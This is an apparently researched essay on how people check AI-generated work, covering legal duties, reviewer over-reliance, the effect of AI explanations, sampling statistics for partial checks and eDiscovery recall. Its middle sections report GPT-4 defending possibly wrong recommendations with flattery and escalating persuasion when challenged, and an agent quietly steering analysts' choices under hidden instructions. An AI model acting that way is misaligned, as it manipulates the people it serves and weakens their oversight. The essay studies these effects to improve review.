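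Institutions have responded with policies, training and sign-offs. These measures are attractive because anyone can confirm that a firm has a policy or that its lawyers attended a course, but Williams thinks they create "the illusion of diligence". Approving a tool can create the same illusion. New York's court system approves AI tools for judges and staff, but approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task, and a busy employee could easily confuse the two.

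Williams also objects that gathering evidence falls to the people least able to do it. In one report, for example, a bar association tells legal aid organisations to set their own acceptable error rates and to record what share of AI outputs their reviewers accept at the first attempt. A high share could mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

Small private tests are weak evidence as well. Suppose a research desk checks 100 statements from a new tool and finds no errors. A tool that gets 3% of statements wrong would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At that error rate, about 70% of 40-statement briefings would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). A desk that relaxed its checking after such a test would be taking more risk than it probably realised.

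Williams uses the Mississippi case as an example, pointing out that the firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output but didn't specify how much verification was enough. The case is a poor example of missing evidence, however, because the lawyer did no verification at all, and she didn't need an error rate to know that this was too little. She also knew that the tool was not built for Mississippi law, which was very useful information about its reliability. The missing evidence would matter more to a conscientious lawyer who had two hours to check sixty citations and didn't know which to read closely.

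Legal duties give people a reason to check even when nobody knows the tool's error rate. A lawyer spends her own time checking, but much of the harm from an unnoticed error falls on her client, the other side and the court, so without a duty she may check too little. The threat of a sanction means that an error could harm her too, and it works as long as she thinks the tool might be wrong. Courts in Aycock's part of the country must choose the mildest sanction that will deter others.

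A fine alone may not give lawyers enough reason to check their briefs. Suppose a lawyer thinks that one unchecked brief in twenty contains an invented case, and that someone will notice half of them. A $3,500 fine then costs her an average of $87.50 per unchecked brief (0.05 × 0.5 × $3,500), which is less than many lawyers charge for half an hour. The two-year bar and the referral to disciplinary authorities, which Aycock ordered for all four lawyers, give a much stronger reason to check. The plaintiff's lawyer did file invented cases again, but that was before Aycock had announced any sanction.

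Sanctions can also discourage honesty. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who filed a document with fabricated quotations. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that he had used AI. The department's investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. On a research desk, an analyst who fears punishment may quietly correct an error after the briefing has gone out, and the client never learns of it. Aycock and other judges have tried to limit this problem by treating candour as a reason for leniency.

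Sanctions have a more basic limit, because judges can punish only the errors that someone finds, and those seldom include omissions. Lawyers who worry about sanctions therefore have a strong reason to confirm that the cases they cite exist and a weaker one to look for what is missing. Williams is right that a duty doesn't help people know where to look, but that is no reason to drop the duty.

Research desks could collect some of the missing evidence during their ordinary reviews. If reviewers check every statement in 25 briefings of 40 statements each and record 30 errors, at least 3% of the tool's statements were wrong. The records would also show whether the errors were mostly in growth rates, dates or claims about market share, so reviewers would know where to spend more time. To estimate how many errors reviewers missed, desks could have a second person check some of the same briefings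 without seeing the first reviewer's corrections.

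## Why reviewers accept wrong answers

When a second person rechecks the same briefings, a research desk can calculate the share of correct statements the first reviewer accepted and the share of wrong statements she caught. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, so it lowers the second share. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, so it requires both shares to be high.

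A single accuracy score mixes the two rates. In the forty-statement briefing, a colleague who approves every statement without checking judges 38 correctly and scores 95%. Another colleague who catches both errors but wrongly queries four good statements scores 90%. The strategy director should prefer the second colleague, because resolving four needless queries takes a few minutes, while a false growth rate could affect what she pays for a company. In a thesis on how people judge misinformation, Yao similarly notes that overall accuracy in experiments can hide different effects on correct and incorrect judgements.

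Reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI's confidence was very high, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and some overrode it even at 95% confidence. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

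### Carelessness and lack of expertise

Reviewers can over-rely on a tool for several reasons. A careless reviewer accepts a wrong growth rate because she never opened the annual report. A reviewer who lacks expertise opens it but doesn't know that a later report may restate the figure. A third reviewer has the time and knowledge to find the error but accepts the figure because she finds the tool's explanation convincing. More time would help the first reviewer and training would help the second, but the third needs to be shown different material.

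The two rates help distinguish these causes. A reviewer who doesn't understand the subject and guesses will reject some correct statements and accept some wrong ones, so both rates fall. A reviewer swayed by the AI accepts more statements of both kinds, which raises the first rate and lowers the second. The people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who had answered a tool's questions showed this pattern. Someone who ticked every box without reading would show it too, and the two cases can be distinguished only with a record of what the reviewer opened.

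Expertise offers some protection. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians, who can form their own view of the image, were more likely to catch its errors.

### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested how the material shown to reviewers affects which errors they catch. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged whether AI-generated answers about three news articles were correct. The articles covered research on threatened animals, and each had five answers, on details such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding.

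A small open model from OpenAI wrote the answers, and one of the researchers found all of them accurate. The researchers then told the model to write plausible wrong answers and mixed these in, so about 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong. One wrong answer said that a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, took place in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three aids. The first was the full article. The second was three paragraphs that software had picked because their wording best matched the question and the AI's answer. The third was a written explanation from an AI.

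| Measure | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last two rows follow from the two rows above them. Let c be the share of correct answers that people accepted and d the share of wrong answers that they caught. With 30% of answers wrong:

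accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6d − 0.3, so d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the group with AI explanations, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. These rates are approximate because 30% was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. In their own analysis of the wrong answers, the researchers also found that the explanation group caught significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

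The differences in overall accuracy, by contrast, were small enough to be due to chance. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with the full document would miss about 8 wrong answers and reject 6 correct ones. People with an AI explanation would miss about 18 wrong answers but reject only 1 correct one. Rejecting fewer correct answers made up for much of the accuracy they lost by missing more wrong ones.

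Accuracy becomes even more misleading when errors are less common. If only 5% of answers were wrong, as in the briefing, and the derived rates stayed the same, the explanation group would score about 95% and the full-document group about 90%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would choose explanations, even though reviewers using them would accept more than half of the wrong answers.

Simple carelessness doesn't explain the result. Irons and colleagues excluded articles that a participant finished in under 30 seconds, as well as those for which the participant never opened the full document or opened one of the shorter aids for fewer than four of the five answers. The explanation group was as confident in its judgements as the other groups, averaging 4.2 on a five-point scale. It also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-document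 group.

The design put the explanation group at a disadvantage, however. Its members could not see the article, so they relied mostly on the explanation and their general knowledge. The instructions told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had actually told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, which may account for many of the errors the group caught. The 41% therefore applies to people who receive a one-sided defence and believe it is a check. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped them much more.

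The participants were also members of the public, not professionals. They had no stake in the answers beyond a payment of about $12 an hour, and no clients were waiting for their work. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept AI explanations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field more broadly. Its review of earlier research finds that controlled studies mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures.

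In an exploratory analysis, the choice of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on short facts, such as the location of a study. The differences appeared in answers that summarised or listed several things. If that holds for professional work, an AI explanation would do less harm when a reviewer checks a headcount than when they check a claim that demand for packaging is strong.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

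An experiment on a more realistic task also found that explanations make people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Each person worked under two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with the same recommendation and written reasons.

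On subjective criteria, people followed the recommendations that came with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without, but on objective criteria the reasons made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way, so expertise may protect reviewers less when a decision depends on judgement than it protected clinicians looking at skin images.

Following recommendations more often improves decisions only if the recommendations are good. Lane and colleagues later compared the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. According to a seminar abstract published by the innovation research group TECHNIS (2026), recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without reasons. People who saw reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have let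 through. They were also less likely to override the AI when they should have.

An earlier account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), is more favorable to explanations. It covers 3,002 decisions and reports that people screened better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. But in both accounts, adding reasons to a recommendation made people more likely to follow it without improving their decisions.

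Other experiments mostly had similar results. An abstract listed by Science to Startup, a site that summarises research, reports that written explanations increased people's reliance on AI predictions, whether right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and laypeople, apparently the same skin study that Zewe reports, and says that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

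In an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of the researchers' paper claimed a "Persuasion Paradox", but a revision posted in August 2026 dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). That result narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that explanations make people catch fewer mistakes, and it does not show that explanations are harmless.

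An explanation helps a reviewer only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model generates both its recommendation and its reasons by producing likely text. A model that has misread a revenue table can therefore write a fluent paragraph about the wrong figure, and a reviewer learns little from how sensible the paragraph sounds.

An explanation can also help by telling the reviewer where to look. In the MIT Solve experiment, people who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with reasons, though they may have clicked because they already doubted it. Still, a reviewer can check "the growth rate comes from the table on page 42" more easily than "the growth rate reflects strong demand across the sector", which she mostly has to take on trust.

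### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the tool whether it is sure. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of management consultants who did this. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

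The model's replies escalated as the consultants kept pressing it. The first replies restated its recommendation with more statistics and supporting information. The next added apologies, flattery and emphasis on how hard it had worked, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultants persisted, the model used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

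*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants in the study as 244 instead of 72. The larger number may include participants who did not challenge the model.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, considers the study dated because it sorts the replies into categories from ancient Greek rhetoric and tested a model from 2023. He also doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, and says a student might reasonably defend their work to a professor in the same way. He thinks the model was imitating how people respond when asked to validate an answer.

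The most damaging of these criticisms is that the task may not have had a correct answer. Without one, the study can't measure how often the consultants gave in to a wrong recommendation. Walsh does say that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, and a tool that defends a mistake is a problem whether or not a person would do the same. But this finding is about how GPT-4 behaved in argument, and today's models may not behave the same way.

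Models can also back down too easily, as some of the tools in McLaren and Rowe's test may have done when asked whether the case was made up. If a tool defends every answer or abandons every answer when challenged, its response doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the answer is accurate, so the reviewer has to open the source.

### A test with a newer model

Nobody seems to have repeated the consultants' exercise with a current model. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the closest trial, in which 50 professional analysts worked with the company's agent Claude Code. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far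 more capable model than GPT-4.

The analysis involved four choices between defensible options, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each choice, the agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for one option, selected by coin flip. The analysts did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The analysts' accounts of their work rarely revealed this influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked these analysts why they had chosen a method would have heard sensible reasons without learning where they came from.

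Both options were defensible, so there was no wrong answer to catch, and relying on the agent was not over-reliance in the strict sense. It may even have been wise. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the effect on the four choices is too large for either problem to explain. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069).

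The trial suggests that a newer model can lead reviewers at a research desk to accept a wrong answer without pressuring them. Suppose an agent decides to include acquisitions when measuring packaging growth, and gives a good reason. The reviewer may adopt the choice and the reason without noticing there was a choice, and she will find nothing wrong when she checks the arithmetic.

### What happens when errors become rare

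As models improve, reviewers find fewer errors and may therefore check less carefully. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every second briefing has a reason to keep checking sources, but one who has found none in the last fifty may start to skim. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

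Checking text is different in that a reviewer who opens the annual report at the right page will probably notice that growth was 4% and not 14%, even if the last error was long ago. The greater danger is that she stops opening the report. No experiment seems to have varied the error rate in AI-written research and measured the share of errors reviewers caught, so the size of the effect in this kind of work is unknown.

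Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An example with invented figures shows why this could happen. Suppose a thorough check takes effort that a reviewer values at £60, and she is rewarded only with a payment for each briefing in which she finds an error. If half of all briefings contain an error, a payment of £120 makes checking worth her while. If one in fifty does, the payment has to be £3,000. Few desks pay reviewers this way, but where the reward is praise for catching errors, it too becomes rarer in proportion to the errors.

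More errors could in principle reach the client with a more accurate tool if the reviewer checks less. If a tool gets 5% of statements wrong and the reviewer catches 74% of the errors (the rate derived for people with the full document in the CSIRO experiment), about 1.3 wrong statements in every 100 reach the client. If a better tool gets 2.5% wrong and the reviewer stops checking, 2.5 in every 100 get through, nearly twice as many. If the tool gets only 1% wrong, fewer errors reach the client than in the first case, even with no check.

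This calculation treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to find. The errors that good models still make may be harder to find, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, and a reviewer used to looking for invented sources could miss more of them.

Better AI can also mislead people who have seen the same evidence as the tool. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a mathematical model from MIT that predicts when an AI assistant will improve a team's accuracy and when it will reduce it. Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, explains that the loss of accuracy occurs when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. An analyst who has read a press release claiming 14% growth may be reassured to find the same figure in the AI's draft, even if the draft relied on that press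 release. She may be more reassured if the tool has a better reputation.

A desk could counter the loss of attention by planting errors. A manager changes two figures in a draft, records the changes, and sees whether the reviewer finds them. This gives reviewers something to find and lets the manager measure the share they catch, which ordinary review records don't allow. The manager must restore the right figures before the briefing goes out. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches a misplaced decimal point may still miss a false claim about demand.

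### Remedies in the design of review

Showing reviewers the relevant source passages has the best direct support. In the CSIRO experiment, people worked about 28% faster with passages than with the full document, and caught at least as many errors. The derived figures suggest they also rejected more correct answers, about 16% compared with 9%, perhaps because the passages didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For a research desk, rejecting a correct answer is usually better than accepting a wrong one, because a colleague can settle a needless query by opening the full report.

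Passages work less well when the answer depends on several parts of a document. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster but missed more key information. In the briefing, a passage from the 2024 annual report would immediately show that the growth rate was wrong, but it would not show the later restatement or the effect of the acquisition. Reviewers need the whole document to check a claim about the state of the business, though a passage is enough to check a single figure.

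Another proposal is to make reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes the design of a document-review tool that works this way. After reviewers complete their own evaluation, the software shows the AI's version beside it, with the differences highlighted and evidence from the document attached. The paper does not test whether reviewers who use the tool catch more errors.

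In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed, so having an opinion first did not protect them much. This is some reason to doubt one of the researchers' suggestions, that agents should ask for the user's position before giving their own. A written first judgement would at least let a manager see which conclusions changed after the AI gave its view and ask why.

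Having reviewers answer before they see the tool's output may work better for facts than for opinions. A colleague could remove the figures from the briefing and give the reviewer the sentence "Packaging revenue grew by __% in 2024". She would fill in the number from the annual report, and the desk would compare it with the tool's. The tool's 14% can't influence her because she hasn't seen it. Cochrane applies the same logic in requiring two people to extract outcome data independently. The main drawback of this method is the extra work.

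Anthropic's researchers also suggest that an agent should present the strongest arguments for both options. Irons and colleagues report that explanations arguing both for and against a claim have shown promise in earlier fact-checking experiments and may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. They also cite a study in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust in an AI and made their answers more accurate. A tool that hedged every sentence would presumably lose this benefit, because readers could no longer tell from the wording which statements to doubt.

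The study of consultants recommends checking facts outside the chat. Nobody appears to have tested this advice directly, but the CSIRO results support it indirectly, since people who saw the source text caught far more errors than people who saw an AI's defence of the answer. A reviewer who checks a source such as the annual report also doesn't have to judge whether the tool's replies are convincing.

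Their other recommendation is to run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. The CSIRO experiment suggests that a desk should be careful how it presents such a system to its reviewers. People who believed that a second AI had checked the answers accepted 86.5% of them, although only about 70% were right. A judge agent could be very useful if it looks for faults and quotes the line of the source that contradicts a statement, but a paragraph of approval might make the reviewer less likely to open the report than if she had no help at all.

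## What checking only part of an output shows

A colleague might open the sources for five of the forty statements in the briefing, find nothing wrong and send it to the strategy director. Partial checks like this are hard to avoid when AI outputs are long. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a deep research report may contain hundreds of claims, and that verifying one can take hours. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, but sampled only 40 claims from each report.

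Lawyers are in the same position. Williams lists partial verification as one option for a lawyer who finds full checking too costly. The lawyer verifies what she can, accepts the risk on the rest and certifies the filing. Opinion 512 seems to allow this, since it ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. How much confidence she should gain when the partial check finds no errors depends on probability.

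### Five clean statements out of forty

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a formula for it. Suppose a text has n statements, f of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks b statements at random. The text passes if none of those b is wrong. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b statements from n, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every error, so:

P(pass | faulty) = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

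For the briefing, with 40 statements, two errors and five checks, this is 501,942 ÷ 658,008, or about 76%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a text which passed has no errors. If p is the chance that it was sound before anyone checked it:

P(sound | pass) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × P(pass | faulty))

Suppose the desk initially thinks a briefing is as likely to be sound as to contain two errors. Out of 200 briefings, 100 are sound and all of them pass. About 76 of the 100 faulty ones also pass. The desk therefore releases about 176 briefings, of which 57% are sound, so passing five checks raises its confidence in a briefing from 50% to 57%.

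| Statements checked | Faulty briefing passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence if the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 57% | 55% |
| 10 | 56% | 64% | 61% |
| 20 | 24% | 80% | 74% |
| 27 | 10% | 91% | 83% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 96% |

With perfect checking, the desk needs 20 checks for 80% confidence and 27 for 90%. Bańka and Chudziak suggest choosing the confidence target by comparing the value of releasing a sound text with the loss from releasing a faulty one. If a sound briefing is worth £1,000 to the desk and a faulty one costs it £4,000, releasing the briefing makes sense only above 80% confidence (4,000 ÷ 5,000), so five checks would be far too few.

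The even prior is an assumption, but changing it doesn't make the check more informative. Finding no errors in five statements multiplies the odds that the briefing is sound by about 1.3, whatever the odds were before. A desk that was 90% sure becomes 92% sure. If every statement independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the briefing has a 13% chance of being error-free before the check and about 17% after it, because 35 statements remain unchecked (0.95³⁵).

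A check that finds an error is much more informative than one that finds nothing. If the reviewer finds an error among her five statements, there is a 95% chance that the other error is among the 35 she has not opened. She should check the rest, because if she corrects only the error she found and releases the briefing, it will almost certainly still contain the other.

### When the reviewer misses errors too

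The formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every error she examines. Suppose she catches 80% of them, slightly better than the 74% derived for people with the full document in the CSIRO experiment. Even if she checks all forty statements, she catches both errors only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In most of the other 36% of cases, she finds one error and misses the other, and could easily conclude that the check had worked.

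The 96% in the table looks better because it covers only briefings in which she found nothing. When she fully checks a faulty briefing, she misses both errors only 4% of the time.

On hard material, experts may do considerably worse than 80%. Huang and colleagues gave specialists difficult scientific claims to judge, hid some with known answers among them, and planted errors in about four-fifths of the hidden claims. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. A packaging revenue figure should be easier to check.

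### Why longer texts pass more easily

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on texts of 10 to 80 statements. They built the texts from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims already labeled for whether the evidence supports them. They made 1,000 texts of each kind and simulated 20 checks on every text.

With two errors in each faulty text and five statements checked per text, 22% of faulty ten-statement texts passed, compared with 88% of faulty eighty-statement texts. Confidence that a passed text was sound fell from 82% to 53%, while the share of all texts that passed rose from 61% to 94%. A manager who tracked only the pass rate would have thought that quality was improving. Keeping that confidence at 80% or higher takes five checks for a ten-statement text and 40 for an eighty-statement one.

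The simulated results matched the formula closely, as they had to, because the software chose statements at random and used the labels to judge them without error. The results confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real AI reports or real people.

Most of the effect of length comes from holding the number of errors fixed while adding correct statements. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept errors at one statement in five as the text grew, confidence fell only from 82% to 76%. At the briefing's error rate, an eighty-statement text would contain four errors and pass a five-statement check 77% of the time, about as often as the forty-statement version. But a longer text from the same tool is less likely to be free of errors, and the even prior does not account for this.

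Bańka and Chudziak recommend either checking more as texts get longer or limiting their length. Shortening helps only a little. If the desk cut twelve correct but useless statements from the briefing, confidence after five checks that found no errors would rise from 57% to 60%.

The paper acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes and don't choose statements at random, that real errors may be correlated, and that some statements matter more than others. In the formula, though, a wrong founding date makes a briefing just as unreliable as a wrong growth rate.

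### Checking the riskiest statements first

An analyst who knows that a tool often gets growth rates wrong will catch more faulty briefings by checking those statements than by picking statements at random. Suppose ten of the forty statements give growth rates or cite market reports, and each error has an 80% chance of being among them. If she checks those ten, a faulty briefing passes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 56% for ten random statements. After a clean result, her confidence in the briefing is 96% instead of 64%.

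The gain depends on her being right about where the errors are. If each error had a one-in-four chance of being in her group, she would do no better than with a random ten, and with a lower chance she would do worse.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested several ways of choosing which answers to check. They prepared 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, and made half of them wrong with changes such as altering numbers, reversing directions and overstating the scope of a finding. They then measured how many wrong answers would go unreviewed if a person had time to check only 20% of the total.

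Choosing answers to review at random left 80% of the wrong ones unreviewed. Ranking them by a risk score, which measured how consistent each answer was with its source, left 60.5%. That was close to the best possible result of 60%, since 144 checks could catch at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, ranking left 15.5% of the wrong ones unreviewed, while random selection would still leave 80%. Targeting therefore seems to help most when errors are rare, which is also when a random check is least informative.

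The choice of score made a big difference. Ranking by self-confidence left 79.3% of the wrong answers unreviewed in the main test, hardly better than chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) reported better results on a different task, sorting tweets about disasters, when the model selected which of its outputs people should check. A research desk shouldn't assume that a tool's low confidence scores identify its errors until it has compared those scores with errors it has found.

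Park and colleagues argue that reviewers should also consider how easily they could fix an error and how much harm it would do. A ranking that added both factors reached about as many wrong answers as the risk score alone, but about 102 of them had a clear correction in the source, compared with 43. However, it left more of the serious errors unreviewed, and the unreviewed share, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%. In one breakdown, the ranking reached 93% of the altered numbers and none of the answers that overstated a finding's scope. At a research desk, reviewers would fix the growth rate but never examine a sentence that applied one country's sales trend to the whole packaging division.

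These figures are probably better than a desk could achieve, since the researchers planted the errors and set the values for severity and ease of repair by hand. Still, the advantage of a good risk score over random choice is large enough that some of it should remain with real errors.

Checking the most consequential statements can be worthwhile even if they are no more likely to be wrong than the others. If the director's offer price depends on six statements, checking those six makes her decision safer. It barely changes the chance that the whole briefing is error-free, but a wrong date for the rival's move to a new head office won't affect her offer. For most desks, a sensible order would be to check the statements that the decision depends on, then the types of statement that the tool most often gets wrong.

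### Sampling in legal document review

Lawyers have used partial checks for longer, in the exchange of documents before a trial. Each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, and a company's archive may hold more than a million. In technology-assisted review, people label some of the documents and software uses the labels to find similar ones. Grossman and Cormack (2013) collected the field's vocabulary in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*. The field's main measures are recall, the share of relevant documents found, and precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant.

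A team can estimate precision by reading some of the selected documents. To estimate recall, it also has to know how many relevant documents it missed, so it reads a random sample of the discarded ones, which lawyers call an elusion sample.

Suppose a team has found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. It reads 1,000 of the discarded documents and finds that ten, or 1%, are relevant. The discarded pile therefore contains about 1,000 relevant documents, and recall is about 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000), or 90%. If the software selected 12,000 documents to find those 9,000, precision is 75%.

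Because the 1% comes from a sample, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts recall between about 83% and 95%. A low percentage in the discarded pile can also be misleading. If the team had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 1% would mean that it had missed half of all the relevant documents.

### A 2026 test with generative AI

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one review, a generative AI tool labelled the documents according to a lawyer's instructions. In the other, a team of 24 people labelled documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software. To evaluate both reviews, an expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. The recall and precision figures below come from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning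 and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), and the hours come from *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron).

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Generative AI tool | Older software with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| People's time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cameron reports that the human team's own quality-control sample, drawn from discarded documents, indicated 100% recall, although a sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. The percentages imply that the older software selected about 71 of the 73 documents the expert judged relevant, and that the reviewers then rejected about 24 of those. The usual elusion sample could not reveal these rejections because it covers only documents that the software did not select. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*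 recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed, including those they marked as irrelevant.

The comparison between the two methods is less clear than it looks in the table. Cormack and Grossman point out that reviewers filtered the older software's selections but not the AI tool's. If the same reviewers had filtered both, recall would be 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI tool. If nobody had filtered the selections, recall would be 97.2% and 88%. The 97.2% is not very impressive, however, because the older software selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A better comparison is with another machine-learning method, which was trained on 2,000 reviewed documents and roughly matched the AI tool. Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves, so they aren't neutral either.

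All of these figures depend on one expert's judgement. When he saw the AI's reasoning for 151 close calls, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. Cameron notes that nobody knows whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him. Other reviewers might also have disagreed with him. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professional reviewers both chose only 16% to 35% of the documents that either considered relevant. A recall of 88% therefore means the tool found 88% of the documents this expert would have chosen.

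### One memo and many similar briefings

Williams objects that such statistics don't carry over to a single piece of writing, and adds that reviewing a memo may take as much work as writing it again. The standard in document review is a rate, but one invented citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents. Cameron makes the same distinction, since nobody has an answer key for a summary or a chronology.

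The objection goes too far for errors of commission. The briefing's forty statements are a fixed set, an analyst can look up the answer for most of them, and Bańka and Chudziak's formula applies to them. But Williams is right that a rate is the wrong standard for a single text. The director needs this growth rate to be right, and knowing that 95% of the statements are correct is little help to her. Checking a sample of the briefing's statements also can't show what the briefing leaves out.

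The objection is much weaker when one tool produces many similar outputs. Suppose the desk checks five random statements in each of forty briefings. It learns very little about any one briefing, but it has a random sample of 200 of the 1,600 statements. If ten are wrong, the tool's error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%. The desk can use that rate in place of the even prior, which was generous for a tool with so many errors.

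Checking a small sample of answers can give a close estimate of a model's overall accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used 8,000 exam questions, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. With only 200 checks in total, their estimates were typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy. When they checked equal numbers from every group instead, the typical error rose to 4.6 points, because small groups used up too many of the checks.

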